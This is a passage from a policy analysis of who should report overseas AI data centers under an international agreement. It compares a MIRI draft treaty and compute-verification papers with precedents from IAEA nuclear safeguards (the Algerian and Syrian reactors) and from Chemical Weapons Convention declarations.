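A reporting clause in a hosting agreement would depend on a wider agreement on notice. The closest thing to one so far is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to prevent companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, was published in November 2025. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train AI. The researchers offer the text as an example and acknowledge that the political will to adopt it is missing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) came out in May, and the IASEAI conference published the draft agreement in its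 proceedings in July.

Three other works deal with verification, or how states could check that others are keeping to an agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect prohibited data centers and training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains, among other things, how states could locate AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. These papers show what their authors assume about who declares what, though they aren't meant to supply treaty clauses.

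| | MIRI draft | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Each party | Countries for data centers, owners or operators for chips | A company or a government | Not assigned in the executive summary |
| Link to the state | "Within their jurisdiction", but also "their" clusters | "Their data centers" | Companies "within its territory" | Not given in the executive summary |
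| Plans or existing facilities | Existing clusters, and chip transfers 14 days ahead | Existing chips, and perhaps buildings that could later hold them | Declared uses of computing power | Construction or operation of prohibited sites |
| Duty for sites abroad | No separate rule | No separate rule in the registry proposal | No separate rule in the summary | No separate rule in the executive summary |
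| Nonparties | Presumption against chip sales, then sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Shared export controls | No rule in the summary | Methods of detection that need no consent |

### Who would declare a cluster

Under the main duty, in Article V of the MIRI draft, each party must ensure that "within their jurisdiction, all covered chip clusters" are "located in facilities declared to the CTB", the Coalition Technical Body that would run the treaty day to day. A *covered chip cluster* (CCC) is a set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 18 megawatts that Speedmatrix leased in Malaysia could power about 800 times that many chips, so nearly every commercial AI data center abroad would count.

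Article II defines 20 terms, but "jurisdiction" isn't one of them. Two states can have jurisdiction at once, as they did with the Japanese hall near Riyadh. If Microsoft ran a cluster in Johor and both Malaysia and the United States had joined the agreement, Malaysia would have jurisdiction over the building and the United States over the parent company.

Most of the draft suggests that Malaysia, as the host state, should give notice. In an appendix on finding existing chips, the researchers expect each country to locate all the clusters "within its borders". If the coalition orders a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, the host state must grant access within 24 hours. A state that leaves the treaty must remove the clusters from its territory or make them unusable. The general law of treaties also supports this reading, since a treaty normally applies to each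 party's own territory.

A lawyer could still argue that the United States must report the site. Under Article I, each party must prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond borders. Article V is inconsistent, because paragraph 5 requires parties to submit "a register of their CCCs", and a cluster that Microsoft owns could count as one of the United States' CCCs. A tribunal would be unlikely to excuse Malaysia on this ground, but a state that didn't want to report a site could make the argument.

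The researchers did consider work split between countries when they drafted the ban on certain AI research. Their notes to Article VIII describe a company in one jurisdiction that hires someone in another to operate chips remotely in a third. They want each state to be responsible for stopping the activity on its side. This works for a prohibition because it does no harm if all three states forbid the same thing. But if all three declare the same chips, someone has to recognize that the declarations refer to a single set.

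The register would help prevent double counting. It must list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. If Malaysia and the United States both listed Microsoft's cluster, the technical body could match the serial numbers and count the chips once. Serial numbers are more reliable for this than a site's address or a company's name, since one campus may have several buildings and one company may use several names.

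Missing notifications are harder to catch, but the draft has a partial remedy. Governments would collect several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and server vendors and compare them with the declared clusters. If 10,000 chips went to a buyer in Johor and appeared on no register, someone could ask Malaysia and the United States about them. The records would be less useful for chips that changed hands informally. The researchers estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

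The register does not require an entry for the owner, operator or tenant. The technical body could know the serial number of every chip at the YTL site in Johor without knowing that Speedmatrix ran them or that Alibaba reportedly used them. It might learn some of this by other means, since it may ask for records of who held the chips during a transfer and may require operators to declare what the chips are doing. But the home state would be difficult to identify from the register alone. Adding the operator and its ultimate parent to the required entries would be a small change.

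Hosts might also object to who receives the register. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, while other parties have no equivalent right. Malaysia would therefore tell Washington about Chinese-operated chips and Beijing about American-operated ones. The draft requires precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, but these wouldn't keep the information from the two governments most likely to act on it.

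### How much warning other states would get

The MIRI draft does not require parties to report planned data centers. Each party must submit a register of its existing clusters within 120 days after the treaty enters into force and update it at least every 90 days. A party could therefore approve a data center, build it and connect it to the grid without having to report it under Article V.

The first required notice would come shortly before the chips moved. Parties must tell the technical body about any planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, and the body must approve it. For an international shipment, the sending and receiving parties must both coordinate with the body on the route, custody and receipt. This would be advance notice in a narrow sense, because the chips can't run before they arrive, but 14 days is much shorter than the about two years that notice at project approval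 might give.

This clause may also leave out the home state. If a Taiwanese manufacturer shipped finished servers to Microsoft in Johor, Taiwan would be the sender and Malaysia the receiver. Being Microsoft's home state would give the United States no role in the transfer, even though Microsoft would probably have been planning the site for years. Taiwan and Malaysia would know about the shipment, but the United States could most easily ask Microsoft what the servers were for.

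The technical body might learn of a large project earlier from its monitoring of chip production, which would cover the manufacture, sale, transfer and installation of new chips. It could identify the buyer from a sale made months before delivery. How useful this would be depends on the monitoring rules, which the researchers leave to an unwritten annex.

An appendix describes steps that could come before the full treaty, and one of them could cover sites abroad more easily than Article V. Every year, the United States and China would exchange confidential information about their "high-consequence AI systems", including the hardware that runs each system and the locations and capacities of the data centers. Because this disclosure is organized by AI system rather than by territory, the United States would naturally list Abu Dhabi if an American system ran there. The two governments would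 also announce major training runs in advance, but the appendix doesn't include advance notice of construction.

Scher and Thiergart come a little closer to proposing notice of the building itself. Besides a register of chips, they suggest that data centers without AI chips may need to register if someone could later convert them to AI use. One possible threshold is power consumption above 1 megawatt, which would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites. A finished hall in Johor awaiting a customer could then appear on the register before its chips did. A hall under construction would not meet the threshold because it would not yet use that much power.

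Wasil and colleagues expect that an agreement might restrict the size, number and location of large computing facilities. Other states would then need to detect sites that broke the rules, either during construction or after they opened. Such restrictions would make an agreement on notice more urgent, because a state can hardly check whether a half-built data center is permitted if no one has told it what the building is for.

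### Tracking chips that one company holds in several countries

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than data centers. They argue that a government could hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s fairly easily, since it would need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters, connected over long distances, might do the work of a single site with 100,000 chips. They also point out that more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers goes to computing other than AI, so a register of all large data centers would mostly list irrelevant facilities. Chips are easier to track from the start because they come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

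This argument works well for finding secret chips but less well for advance notice of commercial projects. A foreign developer in Johor usually isn't hiding its building, and the building exists long before the chips arrive. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both buildings and chips. A combined system could use the building for early warning and later use the chips to correct the count.

The proposed chip register is also clearer about who reports. The owner of the chips or the operator of the data center must register the chips and their location with a central regulator, and a sale requires an update with the new owner and location. A company that held chips in Malaysia would thus have this duty wherever it was headquartered. But the proposal doesn't specify whether the central regulator is national or international. If each state ran its own, an American company with chips in Malaysia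 would need to know whether to register them with Malaysia, the United States or both.

The two researchers ask readers to imagine the United States and China checking each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement, which may explain why they pay little attention to foreign owners. The phrase "their data centers" is clear enough when the two rivals' AI projects are largely at home. It becomes unclear when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, which is not a party to the agreement.

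Baker and colleagues use a framework in which a "Prover" tries to show compliance and a "Verifier" checks it. The Prover can be a company or a government, and a government could impose rules on private companies "within its territory" as part of an agreement. After the Prover makes its declarations, the Verifier checks that the declared uses of computing power are accurate, that the known data centers have no unexplained activity and that nobody has hidden data centers. If the host and home state each left a site for the other to declare, the first two checks would not cover it, and it would have to be found through the third.

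Baker and colleagues' definition of a cluster doesn't fit well with a duty limited to territory, because it counts chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them and together they have the computing power of thousands of high-end chips. A company with 700 such chips in each of six countries would have one cluster of 4,200. Each host would know about its own 700, which might be too few to report, but the company's home government could ask for the total. This seems to me the best argument in these papers for giving the home state some duty to report, although Baker and colleagues don't make it.

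Checking the home state's claim might require other tools. Baker and colleagues say they don't necessarily cover rules on the ownership structures of AI companies, though some of their methods could help. The six layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure power use and the like, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Interviews seem the most useful here, because executives at headquarters are more likely than the site's technicians to know who owns the operator and who rents the chips.

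### What happens when a state has not joined

Suppose the United States joined the MIRI treaty and Malaysia did not. If "jurisdiction" means territory, no party would have to declare Microsoft's existing cluster in Johor. The draft relies on other measures, including restrictions on chip sales. Sales between parties have a presumption of approval, while sales to nonparties, or to entities outside a party's territory, face a presumption of denial. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary would probably have trouble getting new chips, which would limit its undeclared computing power over time, but the chips it already had could run for years.

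The draft allows parties to collect intelligence about dangerous AI activities in nonparty states and encourages them to cooperate but doesn't require it. The coalition's executive council, initially the United States and China, may ask a nonparty for information. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, parties may respond with sanctions and visa bans and eventually with sabotage or military strikes. The draft treats force as a last resort and requires it to be proportionate.

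These powers make the lack of a clear home-state duty more serious. An undeclared American data center in a nonparty state could look suspicious to China even if it were used only to answer customers' queries. The United States could easily avoid that misunderstanding by declaring the data center. Drafters could add one sentence requiring each party to report clusters that its companies own or operate in nonparty states.

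The draft works better when the host has joined and the home state hasn't, because the host must declare foreign-owned clusters too. Customers in nonparty states could keep renting chips located in party states, since the technical body would monitor how the chips were used. In their notes, the researchers mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

Under the draft, a host state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either move all covered clusters out of its territory to a place the council approves or make them permanently unusable. The draft has no exception for foreign-owned chips, so an American company in Malaysia could lose its cluster because the Malaysian government decided to withdraw. If the United States withdrew instead, the clause would apparently not affect the company's chips in Malaysia. The researchers also mention the option of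 moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if its home state left the treaty. That would create many more sites with different host and home states.

A government could accept the treaty's terms without joining it. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but might not be able to sign the treaty as a state. The researchers suggest that it could declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear safeguards. These are international checks on civilian nuclear material, and several AI proposals take them as a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, also borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A host that didn't want to become a party could accept the duty to give notice by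 a similar declaration.

The verification papers help mainly with what parties could find out for themselves. Wasil and colleagues separate methods that need a state's consent, such as inspections, from those that don't, such as satellite images, informants, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence. If the host had not joined the agreement, the parties would have to rely on methods that don't need consent. Customs records, for example, could show that a country had imported far more chips than its known data centers needed. Scher and Thiergart add shared export controls, under which members would apply the same list of restricted countries. They doubt that such controls would hold if a member later decided to break the agreement.

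*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, makes broader use of trade to persuade states to join. An international AI organization would certify states, not individual companies or AI projects, if their regulation met common standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods from uncertified states if AI had played a part in the supply chain, and could also stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to those states. Certification could depend on enforcing both restrictions, so a state that kept trading freely with uncertified states would risk losing access to the other members' markets.

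If the United States and the European Union were certified and Malaysia wasn't, a Malaysian manufacturer that used AI might lose customers in both markets, and a data center in Johor might be unable to replace its chips. These companies would have good reason to press the Malaysian government to meet the standards. The trade restrictions wouldn't bind Malaysia, as a nonparty, because certified states would only be regulating their own imports and exports. The pressure would be much weaker if a few large economies stayed out and kept trading with one another. Customs officers would also often struggle to tell whether AI had contributed to a product.

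Certification concerns a country's regulation, so other states would not learn from it alone where a data center was. An agreement could make notice one of the conditions for certification, but it would then have to settle whether Malaysia's certificate or the American one covered Microsoft's cluster in Johor. If Malaysia's were required, Microsoft would lose access to new chips there until Malaysia qualified. If the American one were enough, Microsoft could continue under American supervision, and Malaysia would have less reason to join.

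## Nuclear reactors built abroad: Algeria and Syria

Nuclear safeguards, a model for several of these AI proposals, already divide reporting between the state where a facility stands and the state that supplies it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the system and sends inspectors to check that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, as they promised in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Even so, Algeria and Syria each began building a reactor in secret with foreign help. Neither Algeria nor its supplier, China, had to report the Algerian reactor. Syria was required to report its reactor but did not.

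### What the host reports and what the supplier reports

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153) sets out the standard safeguards agreement. Under it, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere".

The same three wordings led to different answers for the Japanese hall near Riyadh, but here any one of them is enough. The phrase therefore leaves few gaps in coverage, but if an AI agreement copied it with no other rule, Malaysia and the United States might both have to report the same Microsoft data center in Johor.

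INFCIRC/153 avoids this with a handover rule for nuclear material that moves between countries. The exporting state stays responsible until the importing state takes over, no later than when the material arrives. The two states agree on the exact moment, and a state that the material only passes through has no responsibility for it. A similar rule could work for chips in transit, or for a data center whose home state changes through a sale. It wouldn't settle who reports a finished data center, because the host and the home state both keep their claims as long as it runs.

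In practice the host does most of the reporting. It keeps accounts of its nuclear material, gives the IAEA design information about its facilities and admits inspectors. A state that exports nuclear material in large enough amounts must also notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. But INFCIRC/153 mainly covers material, so a supplier could ship all the parts of a reactor, without the fuel, and not have to report it under INFCIRC/153.

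The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement the IAEA approved in 1997, fills much of that gap. An annex to the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* lists the equipment and non-nuclear material whose export a participating state must report, including complete reactors. Latvia's version, published in the official gazette Latvijas Vēstnesis, requires the report to give the identity and quantity of the goods, the "location of intended use in the receiving State" and the actual or expected date of export. The importing state confirms these details only "upon specific request by the Agency".

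| Duty | Which state has it | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Account for nuclear material and describe facilities | Host | INFCIRC/153 |
| Notify larger exports of nuclear material | Exporting state | INFCIRC/153 |
| Report each export of listed equipment | Exporting state | Additional Protocol |
| Confirm an import of listed equipment, if asked | Host | Additional Protocol |

The importer's confirmation thus depends on the exporter's report. If the exporter doesn't report a shipment, the IAEA may not know to ask the importer about it. The reports also don't always give advance notice, because states send them quarterly and one can arrive after the equipment has left.

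Latvia must also report each export "out of Latvia", whoever owns the exporting firm. Under a similar duty for servers, the United States would have nothing to file if a Taiwanese manufacturer shipped them to Microsoft in Johor. The MIRI draft's rule on chip transfers has the same result. So a nuclear-style duty on supplier states would only partly replace a duty on the company's home state.

The British version of the protocol comes closer to a home-state rule. The UK must report certain nuclear activities "anywhere" if it funds, specifically authorizes or controls them and they have a link to a state without nuclear weapons (UK government, 2024). If a similar rule covered data centers, much would depend on the meaning of "specifically authorizes". An American project abroad might meet that test if its chips needed a US export license. Stargate UAE might not, because its owner and operators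 can now receive chips without a license.

A state still has to get the facts from its companies. The US government's *AP-A through AP-Q various site forms* includes one form for companies to report exports of listed equipment and another to confirm imports. Asking for both lets the government answer as either exporter or importer, but adds paperwork.

A supplier can accept these duties without joining the main treaty. India has never joined the NPT, but its Additional Protocol requires it to provide information on exports of specified equipment and certain nuclear source material, according to an IAEA (2014) note. This is a useful precedent in case a major chip supplier declines to join an AI agreement. But the supplier would have to agree to the duties, and India had good reason to agree because it wanted access to foreign nuclear technology.

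### Algeria: a reactor that no one had to report

On 11 April 1991 the Washington Times reported that China was helping Algeria to develop nuclear weapons. The article relied on anonymous intelligence sources, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents. The sources described a reactor that Algeria was building with Chinese help near the village of Ain Oussera.

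The US government had known about the reactor for some time. Officials had briefed Congress several weeks earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China May Be Giving A-Arms Aid to Algeria*. Neither Algeria nor China had publicly acknowledged working together on the reactor before the American press wrote about it, according to a September 1991 National Security Council report quoted by StrategyPage.

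China didn't join the NPT until 1992, and Algeria until 1995, so neither yet had the duties of membership. The Additional Protocol didn't exist yet either. Leonard Spector, a proliferation expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed to be "operating without restraint". His complaint was reasonable, because China had repeatedly assured the United States that it would not help other countries develop nuclear weapons, but those assurances didn't oblige China to tell the IAEA about a reactor.

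The secrecy made it hard to judge what Algeria was doing. Published estimates of the reactor's size varied widely, which mattered because a larger reactor can generally produce more plutonium for weapons. The State Department confirmed that China had provided nuclear aid but not that the aid was for weapons. Other stories followed, including one that Iraq was helping Algeria build a bomb, which Algeria denied. The Federation of American Scientists' *Algeria* finds that some of the unattributed reports conflict with Algeria's documented actions.

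The George H. W. Bush administration then asked China, the reactor's supplier, for help in dealing with the controversy, according to declassified papers summarized in the History News Network's *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance*. In February 1992, ten months after the first article, Algeria signed an agreement that placed the reactor under IAEA safeguards. Algeria's other research reactor, which an Argentine company supplied, is also under safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

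Algeria accepted safeguards on the Ain Oussera reactor almost three years before it joined the NPT. A host that stayed out of an AI agreement could likewise agree to report one large campus. This might be easier to negotiate than full membership, especially if the company's home state made reporting a condition of sending the chips. But Algeria agreed only after the project had become public and the United States had raised it with China. A host whose data center was still secret would face much less pressure.

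### Syria: a host that stayed silent

Syria ratified the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement has been in force since 18 May 1992, according to an IAEA fact sheet. So it was already bound when it began building a reactor at Dair Alzour (also known as al-Kibar), in its eastern desert, without telling the IAEA. Israel bombed the site in September 2007.

The following year, US officials said publicly that the building had been a nuclear reactor. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Bashar al-Assad's government denied any undeclared nuclear activity, obstructed the investigation and cleared the site. In *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor*, Schulte (2010), a former US ambassador to the IAEA, blamed the Syrian government for the stalemate and said the reactor's remains were buried in 2008.

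The IAEA therefore had to rely largely on indirect evidence. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2011), Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general at the time, compared US intelligence, mainly high-resolution aerial photographs, with public sources. The United States urged him to request a *special inspection*, which goes beyond routine visits, but he didn't. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The agency also had information suggesting that North Korea was helping to build it, according to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026).

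In June 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in noncompliance. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) recalls that the Board based its finding on the undeclared construction and Syria's failure to provide required information. Russia and China voted against the resolution. Since both can veto action in the UN Security Council, the Carnegie commentary correctly predicted that the Council would not act.

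Syria still didn't report the reactor. The duty gave other states a legal basis for objecting, and the finding stayed on the record, but the missing information didn't emerge for another fifteen years. An AI agreement that required only the host to report could have the same problem if a host with powerful allies decided to hide a site.

### What inspectors have learned since 2024

The first new evidence came in 2024, when the IAEA took samples at three locations linked to Dair Alzour. At one of them it found a significant number of natural uranium particles that came from human activity, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new government agreed in June 2025 to give inspectors unrestricted access.

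In a letter of 17 July 2026, Syria told the IAEA about a site that inspectors hadn't known of. Rafael Grossi, the agency's current director general, said inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages in August to reach the material inside (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). US officials had reportedly described the material as yellowcake, a refined uranium ore. Inspectors instead found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Apparently, even a government with excellent intelligence can know that material exists but misidentify it.

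The IAEA's report of 1 September confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor, and listed a plant that made the fuel and the place where Syria stored it. AFP's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026) reports that part of the evidence came from excavation at Dair Alzour, which uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Grossi said the reactor was almost complete and would have been very efficient at producing material for weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged".

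Syria has now filed the accounting reports and design information it owed, about 19 years after the bombing. The duty belonged to the Syrian state, so it passed to the new government. A duty that fell only on a company might have ended if the company had closed. This modestly supports making states responsible for AI notices, even when companies supply all the facts.

On 9 September the Board voted unanimously to end the investigation. *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (Liechtenstein, 2026) describes applause in the room. The resolution notes that Syria has remedied the breaches found in 2011, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Yönetim Kurulu, Esed rejimi döneminden kalan Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* (2026). The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States* (2026) points out that some sample results were still outstanding.

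### The missing supplier

The Board closed the case without establishing what North Korea did. US intelligence agencies concluded long ago that North Korea had helped to build the reactor, and the European Union notes that the reactor's design resembles that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. This is fairly strong evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show who supplied which parts, or when. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said the September report left out the full scope of Syria's cooperation with North Korea.

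It's not clear that anyone will find out more about North Korea's involvement. Grossi said in September that nobody had asked him to investigate it further, and *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance* (Pescali, 2026) adds that no UN panel remains to track it. The Washington Institute reported that US agencies weren't sure who had paid the North Koreans, though one theory was that Iran had.

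North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and has never accepted the Additional Protocol, so it had no duty to report exports of reactor equipment. Syria has no Additional Protocol either, although the European Union and Britain urged it in September to adopt one. So the IAEA couldn't have used the protocol to make Syria confirm an import, even if another state had reported the export.

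### What a supplier's report would have added

If China had reported the export along the lines of the Additional Protocol, the IAEA would have known that China was supplying a reactor and where Algeria meant to use it. A description of the equipment would probably have settled most of the argument about the reactor's size. Other governments could have asked about safeguards during construction, without waiting for a leak. But inspectors would still have needed Algeria's agreement to enter.

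A supplier's report would have been more useful in Syria, because the host was concealing the project. Before the bombing, the IAEA could have compared the report with Syria's declarations and asked why they omitted the reactor. It would also have had a record that Syria couldn't hide. In September, Britain asked for updates on where the nuclear material came from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*), and a list of exports might still answer that question.

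It's hard to imagine North Korea sending such a report, however. A second reporting state helps when the host is hiding something and the supplier isn't, or when the host doesn't know enough. It does little when both want secrecy. Other states then have to rely on intelligence, which uncovered both reactors, but governments didn't all get the same information at the same time.

For AI data centers, the more common problem may be a host that is willing to report but lacks the facts. Malaysia has asked the United States for importers' names, which a supplier's report could provide. The host could then confirm the supplier's data by checking it against the building, the reverse of the nuclear confirmation step.

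### Where data centers differ

A reactor is large, unusual and normally designed for a particular site, whereas AI chips are mass-produced and widely sold. Chips can pass through a server manufacturer and a distributor before installation, so the first exporter may not know the final address. If the exporter has to give a "location of intended use", it may truthfully name a warehouse rather than the data center.

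The Additional Protocol's list of equipment isn't designed for goods that are resold as much as AI chips are. An AI agreement could handle this by requiring a new report whenever a large batch of chips changed hands or arrived at a data center. A high threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it would also encourage companies to split their orders to stay below it.

Fissile material is also easier to keep under one accounting system because few people have a legitimate reason to hold it. Grossi told reporters that the IAEA wants to know where Syria's uranium is "until the last gram". No international body keeps accounts like this for AI chips. Even uranium accounts depend on inspectors' access to nuclear sites. Inspectors still haven't returned to the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA doesn't know how much of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of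 highly enriched uranium remains. After an attack on a data center, other states might be just as unsure how many of its chips had survived or where the operator had moved them.

A home-state report is also more useful for data centers than these cases suggest, because the foreign company may operate the site rather than only supply it. Algeria and Syria were building reactors for themselves, with foreign suppliers. An American company that runs a data center in Johor knows when the chips are changed and who rents them, and its home government can keep asking it for years after construction ends. China's role in Algeria was closest to that of a chip supplier, which may lose track of its products soon after selling them.

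The motives also differ, since Syria was hiding a reactor well suited to making weapons material, while most commercial data centers need customers, lenders and a grid connection, and their owners often advertise them. Syria's silence is therefore weak evidence of how Malaysia would treat an ordinary cloud project, where confusion over who should send the notice is a more likely reason for missing it. The Syrian case is a better guide to sites like those the UAE is reportedly considering in its mountains, especially if an American chip supplier were willing to help keep them secret.

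## Chemical weapons: two states report the same thing

Under nuclear safeguards, an importing state confirms a shipment of equipment only if the IAEA asks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies much more on reports from both sides. The treaty bans chemical weapons and restricts trade in chemicals that a state could use to make them. It requires two states to report the same thing when one has left chemical weapons on the other's territory, and when listed chemicals cross a border between them. The Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives both reports and compares them. The two states' reports on abandoned weapons in China match almost exactly, but importers' and exporters' reports on large chemical transfers usually don't match.

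### Weapons that Japan left in China

Japanese forces secretly buried or abandoned a huge number of chemical weapons in China just before their defeat in 1945, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The weapons have since been found in more than 120 locations. In the Convention's terms, China is the *territorial state* and Japan is the *abandoning state*. For a data center, the nearest equivalents are the host and the home state.

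The OPCW's *Section G* (2008), a chapter of its handbook on declarations, requires both states to declare the weapons within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for them. The territorial state has 180 days to report any weapons it discovers later. According to the treaty text published by FAS, the abandoning state must report the location, type, quantity and condition of the weapons as far as it can, along with how it abandoned them. The territorial state must report practically the same facts.

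But the two governments tend to learn different things. China hears about a weapon when someone digs it up, while Japan is more likely to have the army's records. The OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022* (2022), which the two countries drafted together, takes account of this difference.

| Task | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Original declaration | Declares weapons on its territory | Declares weapons it left in China |
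| New finds | Tells Japan about possible weapons | Investigates and confirms them, then declares them to the OPCW |
| Old records | Receives information from Japan | Looks for information on where the army left weapons |
| Destruction | Cooperates | Carries it out and pays |

Japan pays because the Convention requires the abandoning state to supply all the necessary money, technology, experts and facilities. The territorial state has to provide only "appropriate cooperation", according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

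This rule may discourage states from declaring. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counts four states that have reported abandoned chemical weapons on their territory. Japan is the only state that has reported leaving any in another country, so three of the four reports have no matching declaration. Some abandoning states may not know what they left behind, but any state that declares abandoned weapons also accepts the cost. An AI agreement could have the same problem if a home state became liable for the data centers it reported.

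The Convention has a partial remedy for a missing declaration. The Secretariat inspects the weapons and, if necessary, establishes where they came from and who abandoned them. In June 2024 it sent a mission to Germany to verify the quantity of weapons that Germany had declared as abandoned.

### How the two counts came to match

At the end of 2024, China had declared 153,677 items and Japan 153,665. The difference of 12 items is less than a hundredth of one percent. The OPCW doesn't explain the difference, but one government may have filed a little later than the other.

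China and Japan do most of the reconciling before they file. They investigate sites jointly, and Japan declares what it has confirmed. They also met the Secretariat twice in 2024 to discuss technical and practical questions. The close match is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each government had counted alone. If Malaysia and the United States reviewed their lists of data centers together before submitting them, the lists would nearly always agree, even if both states had overlooked a site or preferred to leave one out. Inspectors can provide a more independent check, and the OPCW carried out 14 inspections at abandoned-weapons facilities in 2025.

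Japan's ambassador to the OPCW, Michii (2026), gave the most recent count in March. The table compares it with figures from the OPCW and the Embassy of Japan in the Netherlands. The first row shows the number of items found, taken from an OPCW (2017) account of an earlier visit to China. The other rows show the number of items Japan had declared.

| Date | Found or declared | Destroyed | Awaiting destruction |
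|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | about 56,000 | about 46,000 | about 10,000 |
| End of 2024 | 153,665 | 118,620 | 35,045 |
| End of August 2025 | 163,714 | about 133,659 | about 30,055 |
| End of February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 33,755 |

Japan had destroyed about 82 percent of the declared items by February 2026. But the number awaiting destruction had grown since August, because in those six months Japan declared more than 19,000 new items and destroyed nearly 16,000.

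The declared total also leaves out weapons still in the ground, so two matching declarations can both be far below the true number. In 2017 the OPCW cited an estimate of 330,000 items buried at Haerbaling, in northeastern China, on top of the 56,000 already found around the country. The total has since grown by about 127,000. Even if all of those came from Haerbaling, about 200,000 would remain there, assuming the estimate was right.

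China and Japan agree on the count but still dispute Japan's performance. They sent the OPCW's Executive Council separate progress papers in February 2026, five days apart. Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025) quotes China's complaint that an earlier Japanese report dwelt on destruction and investment and avoided "the fundamental problems". Japan says it has spent enormous sums and worked continuously.

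The Chinese delegation said in November 2026 that Japan had missed four deadlines and might miss a fifth in 2027, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). It also said Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 percent in a year. These are China's figures, and a smaller budget doesn't necessarily mean slower work, since Japan has already installed large destruction facilities at Haerbaling. China's demand for accurate information on burial sites is harder to answer, because China can't tell from the weapons it finds what Japan's records might still contain.

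The head of the OPCW and a Council delegation visited some of the sites, according to *OPCW’s visit to China offers an objective view* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Visits and inspections can show how the work is going, but they can't settle how much Japan should spend.

### Why exporters and importers disagree

The Convention's trade rules depend on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, and industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Schedule 2 falls between them.

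For each chemical in Schedules 2 and 3, a party declares how much it exported to and imported from every other country in the previous calendar year. These are national totals, so the OPCW doesn't see individual shipments. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two kinds of mismatch. Either one state declares a trade above the threshold and the other declares nothing, or the two amounts differ by more than the threshold. For Schedule 3 the threshold is 30 tonnes. For Schedule 2 it is 1 tonne, 100 kilograms or 1 kilogram, depending on the chemical.

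| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | Mismatched | Share mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% |

The mismatches in 2023 trade involved 89 states, so a few careless governments can't be responsible for all of them. The rate of mismatches has also barely changed in four years.

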